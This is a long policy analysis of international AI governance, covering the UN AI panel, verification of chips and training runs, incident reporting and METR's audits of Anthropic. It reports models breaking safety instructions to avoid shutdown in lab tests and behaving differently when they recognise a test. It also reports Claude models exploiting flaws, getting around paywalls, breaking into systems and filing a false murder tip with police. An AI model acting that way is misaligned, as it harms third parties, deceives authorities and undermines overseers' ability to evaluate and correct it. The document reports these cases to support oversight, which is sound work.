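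Anyone could apply to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests.

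The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States forced a vote on its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because one of the members is Russian. The American delegate said that the Panel exceeded the UN's competence and that its members had not been chosen transparently.

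Governments have less control over the Panel's text than over the IPCC's. They appoint the members but don't approve a summary line by line, and the UN secretariat can't change the findings. This helps the Panel publish quickly. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The drawback is that no government has agreed to any sentence in the report. The members claim only "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point.

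The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* is mostly about the gap between what AI can do and what governments can check. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The report also says that ministers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The Panel published a brief on helping countries build their own AI capacity in November, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

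The Panel has no budget of its own. The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support it from existing UN resources and invites governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided that the UN publishes their gifts. An AI company could therefore help pay for the body that assesses its products. Outsiders could see the gift, but the Panel would still depend on donors. In a review due to begin in 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel continues.

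### The Global Dialogue

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI. The two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Panel presented its report. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), Guterres announced several initiatives, including a global fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. He later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion of AI before.

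The second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel. The Dialogue's co-chairs have a harder task, because they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" of what international AI governance should cover first.

### A second scientific report and a network of testers

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and overlaps with it. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs both. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had the final say over the content. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose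 AI, while the Panel also considers issues such as jobs, schools and human rights. Publishing two reports under one chair could confuse ministers, but only the Panel has a mandate from the whole UN membership.

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, and in November 2024 the United States formed a network with nine other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes the network's work as joint testing and safety evaluation of frontier models. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

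The network has no treaty and can't demand access to a model. Each institute tests only what it can access under its own country's law or an agreement with the developer. China was not a founding member, although Beijing has its own institute, where Zeng works.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they began a new dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The United States had also announced a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Such a channel lets one government warn or question the other, but gives neither a right to check the answer.

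Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said the US and China share the risk from AI but remain competitors. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military AI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

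### The call from Barbados

At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, as aviation authorities do. He also asked for common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

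He did not say which body would do the overseeing, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

At the General Assembly's main week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the difficulty is with the two countries whose companies build the models. The United States had already made its position clear in February, when its delegate told the Assembly that it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. In September, Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement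 that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

China sounds friendlier to the UN. It voted for the Panel and has proposed a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Guterres's call without comment from the Chinese government. China gave up little by voting for a panel that can't inspect anybody, so the vote doesn't show how it would respond to independent oversight of Chinese companies.

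Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown in AI, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its use needed to spread more quickly, especially in poorer countries.

Some companies would prefer a smaller group of governments. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested at a private lunch with leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that the United States lead an alliance of countries to write the rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Canada was in favour but that nothing binding came of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026)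 reported that experts and former government evaluators suspect the companies' warnings are partly meant to let them write their own safety rules. An alliance without China would also exclude the main rival of the companies it covered.

### Copying the IPCC

Governments have already acted on the proposal for a scientific panel. In October 2023 a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a body modelled on the IPCC. The Secretary-General's advisory group on AI recommended a panel in 2024, and governments set up the UN Panel a year later.

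The United States objects that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The UN answers that the Panel can't set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The complaint about secretive selection is harder to dismiss. The UN published its criteria and the 40 names, but three UN bodies screened the candidates and Guterres chose the list, so the Assembly could only accept or reject it.

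Critics can also object that a yearly report is too slow for AI. The Panel partly accepts this point, since it expects to update its preliminary report during the year and publish briefs between reports.

### Copying the IAEA or the OPCW

The idea of an inspectorate came from the AI industry. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most powerful systems. Above some capability threshold, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then adopt them. Guterres said the next month that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it.

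His advisory group's 2024 report did not recommend creating an agency, but said that governments might need one with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

The idea returned in September 2026, just before world leaders met at the UN. A candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The next day, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü argued that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, and it removed Syria's declared chemicals during that time. But nuclear weapons and infectious diseases offer very different models, because only the nuclear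 inspectors have a right of entry.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October that calls for a comprehensive ban are understandable, but that verifying one would be practically impossible. Governments and companies keep their most advanced work secret. AI has a vast number of users, serves both civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems. He added that the Pentagon's attitude matters, because American commanders know how hard AI is to control.

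Supporters of an inspectorate can answer that it wouldn't need to watch every user. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and the Panel's preliminary report estimates that the United States has 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Inspectors with access to the large sites in those two countries would cover about 90% of that capacity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check training runs. Specialised chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and the developer would have to show that these matched the training it had reported.

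This reply answers Kozyulin's objection as it applies to training, but not to what happens after training. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no inspector can recall the copies, and Roytburg reported that China is using freely available models to win support abroad. The reply also makes the plan depend on the United States and China, and the United States has said it won't hand over authority.

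### Copying ICAO

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect governments instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for how a country oversees its AI developers, then certify the countries that met them. Trager's colleagues on the paper include Allison Carnegie, who studied how governments share intelligence with the IAEA, and Ranjit Lall, who studied the autonomy of international organisations.

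Other governments would penalise an uncertified country by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains use its AI, and could also stop selling it specialised chips. Certification could require a country to apply both restrictions, so every new member would increase the pressure on uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues took parts of this design from ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping.

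The organisation would examine a country's laws and regulators, which is politically useful because companies would not have to show their models to foreign inspectors. Governments would not have to open their military programmes either, because the scheme would cover only civilian AI. But that limit excludes the uses that worry Guterres most. He told the Barbados summit that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

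Customs officers would struggle to tell which goods AI had helped make. Certifying countries reduces that problem, because an importer could treat all AI-related products from an uncertified country the same way, but somebody would still have to decide which products count as AI-related. A larger problem is that blocking American or Chinese AI would deprive a government's own businesses of tools they depend on, whereas banning an unsafe airline does it little harm.

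China would resist the chip restrictions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed organisation, says that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made cooperation harder. It calls for a system centred on the UN. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, also worked on the certification proposal. The two positions are partly compatible, since any country could escape the restrictions by meeting the standard, but this would reassure China only if it had helped write the standard.

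Some leaders favour attaching conditions to market access. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that AI developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted sales by foreign companies to be conditional on a right to cut off their models in an emergency. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway have issued a separate call for control of frontier models, and that a Finnish minister said the summit had heeded it.

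## Which features of the older agencies could an AI body have?

Each feature that helped an older agency worked under particular conditions. An AI body could use the same features only where those conditions also hold for AI. In several cases, they hold for most countries but not for the United States and China.

### Rules that countries would keep anyway

Governments keep to the ITU's frequency plans because a country that departs from them usually spoils its own signals. Shared methods for testing AI create nearly the same incentive. If institutes in London, Tokyo and Singapore score a model in the same way, each can reuse the others' results, and a developer doesn't have to pass three different tests. An institute that uses its own method loses these benefits. In November 2024 American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small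 differences in method changed the results. All three had reason to remove the differences, and in 2025 the international network they belong to went on to run joint tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Governments may still quarrel over whose method to adopt, because each will prefer tests on which its own country's models do well.

Common formats for reporting incidents also suit this kind of rule. In 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework with 29 criteria, and a government that uses it can compare its cases with those of others that use it. But a format helps only if people report incidents, and whoever caused an embarrassing one may prefer not to.

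A limit on how capable a model may be is more like the agreement between neighbouring FM stations to keep their signals weak, which each station gains by breaking. The temptation depends on how dangerous a government thinks the forbidden model would be. Suppose that getting ahead is worth 10 to a government, that losing control of the model would cost it 100, and that it puts the chance of losing control at *r*. If its rival keeps to the limit, breaking it pays only if

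10(1 − *r*) > 100*r*,

which means that *r* must be below about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 2% will be tempted to cheat, while one that puts it at 20% would keep to the limit without any inspectors. Governments are far from agreeing on that number. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the atomic bombs of 1945 had made the danger plain before governments founded the IAEA, whereas experts still argue about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

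### Who could punish a violator?

An AI body would need outsiders who can refuse access at little loss to themselves, as aviation regulators can when they turn away an unsafe airline. The candidates are governments that control access to markets, chips or cloud computing.

The European Union already has a law of this kind for its own market. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw the model if lesser measures fail. The EU has its own reason to act because its citizens use the models, but a ban would also hurt its own businesses, as with the import restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose.

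Chips are a stronger lever. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes, as Trager and colleagues do, that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 makers. American companies design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

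As in aviation, the threat of being shut out works only on governments that would lose a lot from it. The loss would be large for a country that buys all its advanced chips abroad. It would be close to zero for the United States, because nobody can cut off American companies. China is in between, since it wants American chips but also makes some itself, and every year of restrictions gives it more reason to make its own.

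The existing export controls also have gaps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under these controls, released a model that it said rivalled the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. That same month, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. A country whose airlines lose landing rights regains them by fixing its regulator, but the threat of losing access to chips does nothing for safety if a country can regain it by paying.

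Cloud computing is the closest match to landing rights, because a provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery. Most countries would feel the loss of access. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Governments could treat cloud companies as they treat banks under the FATF's rules against money laundering, and penalise any that rent computing power to uncertified developers without checking their status. But this would have little effect on the largest developers, because Google, for example, owns its data centres and is itself a cloud company.

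Nor could an AI body rely on the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

### What inspectors could count

The IAEA's bookkeeping would suit chips better than it suits plutonium, because each chip has a serial number and inspectors can count chips exactly. Belfield suggests a register of advanced chips, a record of each change of owner, and random audits. The audits could be small. If 1% of the chips on a site's list are missing and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, whether the site has 30,000 chips or 300,000.

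Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes one method in which they send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time, and the inspectors learn nothing about the content of its work.

The number of chips a cheat would have to hide depends on how long the training run lasts. A 2025 California law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. With *n* chips, a training run of that size takes 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × *n*) seconds. The table assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

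| Hidden chips | Electricity | Time to train the model | Time two years later, if better algorithms cut the work to a third each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 11 months |
| 5,300 | 7 megawatts | 18 months | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |

At about $30,000 each, $160 million buys some 5,300 chips, so that one smuggling network could have supplied roughly the number in the second row. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city and would be very hard to hide, but one with 5,300 would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

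### What they could not count

The last column shows the main weakness of counting chips. Better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a cheat needs, and inspectors can't physically measure algorithms because they are ideas. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites.

Copies of finished models are harder still to track. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive and could be sent abroad in 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The accounting checks that can reveal a theft of plutonium would miss a copied model, because the original is still in place.

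A model can also change after inspectors approve it. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safety training. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the model file, which changes if anyone alters a single weight, but they would need access to a company's servers to check that it is using the same file.

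Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Upstox.

### Which checks are ready?

Researchers have proposed combining methods so that a cheat has to defeat several at once. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each approach had an even chance of missing a violation, and those chances were fully independent, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the three that rely on people. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the devices have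 not yet been built or stress-tested.

Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how much they rely on features built into the hardware. James Petrie and colleagues (2025) designed a sealed, tamper-resistant case that would hold the AI chip and a second processor to check that the chip follows agreed rules. Gomes would have chips certify what they are running, with an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee them, but acknowledges that older chips lack the necessary features. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, relies more on tracking chips and monitoring their use. It would limit the scale of training and restrict some kinds of research. The research restrictions would be especially hard to verify because a few people can do research almost anywhere.

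Inspectors can also check roughly where a chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

| Method | What it could show | State of readiness in December 2026 |
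|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and electricity records | Where the large data centres are | Usable now, but misses small sites |
| Register of chips, with random checks | Whether chips have gone missing | Needs no new technology, but governments have not agreed on a register |
| Visits to data centres | Whether a site matches its declaration | Needs only the host government's consent |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects | Usable now, but weak where the government itself is cheating |
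| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists, but its use is voluntary |
| Security features in chips | Whether a chip is running what its owner reported | Partly available in newer chips; not proven against a determined government |
| Devices attached to chips | How much work the chips do, and of what kind | Research stage |
| Checks of saved snapshots against reported training | Whether a developer trained the model it declared | Research stage |

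Inspectors could start with the methods that find and count hardware, while methods that show what the hardware is doing need more work. Finding and counting chips would be enough to check a limit on their number or location, but not a promise to avoid dangerous capabilities.

Rival governments can also verify an agreement without an agency. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites under the first START treaty of 1991. Each side's inspectors kept watch around the clock at some of the other's factories and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The last treaty in the series, New START, broke down for reasons that had little to do with missiles. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support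 for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States and China could count each other's data centres in the same way, but a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan, might end the visits.

### Reports from the companies themselves

Until inspectors have such access, outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which its Claude models did things on real websites that they shouldn't have. In some cases the models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others they got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

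In one case Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, saying it recalled someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

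The police learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

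As with disease outbreaks, the incentive to report is weakest where nobody else is likely to find out. The police did not know that an AI had written the false tip, so Anthropic could probably have kept this quiet, but it disclosed it. OpenAI also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But companies that look hard for problems and publish what they find seem more dangerous than those that say nothing, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is safe.

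Even a company that wants to report every incident may miss some. In July Anthropic announced three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of some 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Preparing for an outside review exposed the gap, much as inspectors' questions exposed the gaps in Syria's declaration.

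A deadline would not have solved this. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only from when they discover it. An AI body could look for signs of trouble itself, as the WHO does. The OECD already runs a public database of AI incidents, which recorded about 400 in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The database draws on news reports, so part of that rise may reflect greater press interest, and it can't include events that nobody has made public. Its entry on the break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), mentions three organisations because Anthropic had not yet announced the fourth incident. An AI body could add reports from the people affected, such as website owners who notice odd submissions.

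### Getting experts inside

The OPCW can hire chemists from universities, industry and defence laboratories in dozens of countries. But a few companies hold most of the knowledge of how the leading AI models work. They can pay their best researchers many times a UN salary, and they treat their methods as trade secrets.

Governments can still build expert teams. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which it asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Government staff, not the company, found this. But AI inspectors can also cause the harm they are looking for. In this case the institute had deliberately left the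 model connected to the internet, which it no longer does.

METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an outside reviewer's conclusions depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment here means the danger that models pursue aims their makers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

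Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because the company's safeguards or training made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could judge whether the argument held together but could not check the evidence behind it, like an inspector who reads a declaration without visiting the plant.

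Anthropic announced much wider access on 15 October. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that the company gave six METR staff desks, company computers and nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. On 5 November METR published two results of a study done with high access.

| | October review | November studies |
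|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company's internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other unpublished data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto or redact; did neither | Could redact unpublished information, but METR could say so |
| Main conclusion | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment probably low, but the report doesn't establish it | Risk from AI doing AI research was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold |
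| What outsiders can check | The reasoning | Little of the most important evidence |

The conclusion about the threshold comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, which is more than most auditors do, but readers can't fully check its judgement. METR also says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

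The OPCW has two laboratories test each sample. An AI body could similarly have two teams from different countries examine the same evidence in confidence, and publish only whether they agreed. That would be hard to arrange between American and Chinese experts, since each government would fear that the other's team was there to learn how the models work.

No company is obliged to let METR review it. Four American developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Reviewers who depend on an invitation can usefully correct a willing company, as METR did in May when it found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)). But inspectors need a legal right of entry to review a company that refuses.

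### Money and votes

Funding is one of the easier features to copy. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the world's five to ten largest developers, and expected their training runs to cost billions of dollars each. If ten runs a year cost $1 billion apiece, a levy of 1% would raise $100 million, roughly what the OPCW spends. An AI body could enforce the levy by cancelling the certificate of any developer that doesn't pay, much as the ITU enforces its filing charges. The levy would have to be compulsory and fixed by governments, or the companies could use it to pressure their inspectors. Most of the companies are American, so the body would also lose income if Washington forbade them to pay.

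Fair participation is harder because most countries have no frontier developers. If every country had an equal vote, governments with no developers to inspect could decide what happens to American and Chinese companies, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that. The IAEA's Board is a possible compromise. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22, taking geography into account. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for the leading AI powers, as long as none of them had a veto.

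The terms on which states join an agency seem to matter as much as the seats they get. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review of 43 studies, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. China would probably see a chip agreement that froze America's lead the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

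Poorer countries have other reasons to join. The IAEA and the OPCW help members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. Wasil and colleagues expect an AI agreement to attract members by sharing safe applications. An AI body could offer computing time, training for regulators or access to tested models.

### Can a scientific panel keep up?

Governments have already copied the IPCC's main feature, a panel of independent scientists, because doing so commits them to little. But the IPCC assesses physical processes that change slowly, and its authors can read almost all the relevant research in journals. The UN's AI panel studies products that companies replace every few months, and much of the best evidence about them is confidential.

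If the evidence in a yearly report is four months old on publication, it will be 16 months old when the next report replaces it. On average, a minister who consults the report will rely on evidence that is ten months old. A quarterly brief that takes one month to write would cut that average to two and a half months. The International AI Safety Report took this approach in the autumn of 2025, when it published two short updates between its yearly editions.

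Even a specialist reviewer with good access struggles to keep up with new models. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. A panel can therefore be most useful on questions that change slowly, such as how reliable a kind of test is or what a safety argument has to prove. It could leave assessing the newest models' abilities to the national institutes that test them.

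### The features compared

| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enforcing rules on test methods and incident formats | Transferable | Each country gains by using the same methods as the others |
| Self-enforcing limits on capability | Doubtful | A government that thinks the risk is small gains by cheating |
| Penalties from outsiders, against most countries | Transferable with changes | They depend on foreign chips and cloud services, but the suppliers would have to tie access to safety |
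| Penalties from outsiders, against the United States and China | Doubtful | Nobody can cut off American companies, China makes its own chips, and both have a veto in the Security Council |
| Verification of chips and data centres | Transferable with changes | Inspectors can count them now, but need governments' consent and better ways to check their use |
| Verification of copied models and better algorithms | Doubtful | Copying leaves no gap in the accounts, and ideas can't be counted |
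| Incident reporting | Transferable with changes | Companies can miss or hide incidents, so the body needs its own sources |
| Expert staff with access | Transferable with changes | Governments can hire testers, but need a right of entry and a way to protect trade secrets |
| Secure money | Transferable | The cost is small next to the industry's spending, though a large payer could still withdraw |
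| A fair say for members | Transferable with changes | Reserved seats could satisfy the leading powers, if the rules don't freeze one country's lead |
| Scientific assessment | Transferable with changes | Governments have already set up a panel, but it needs frequent short briefs and access to confidential evidence |
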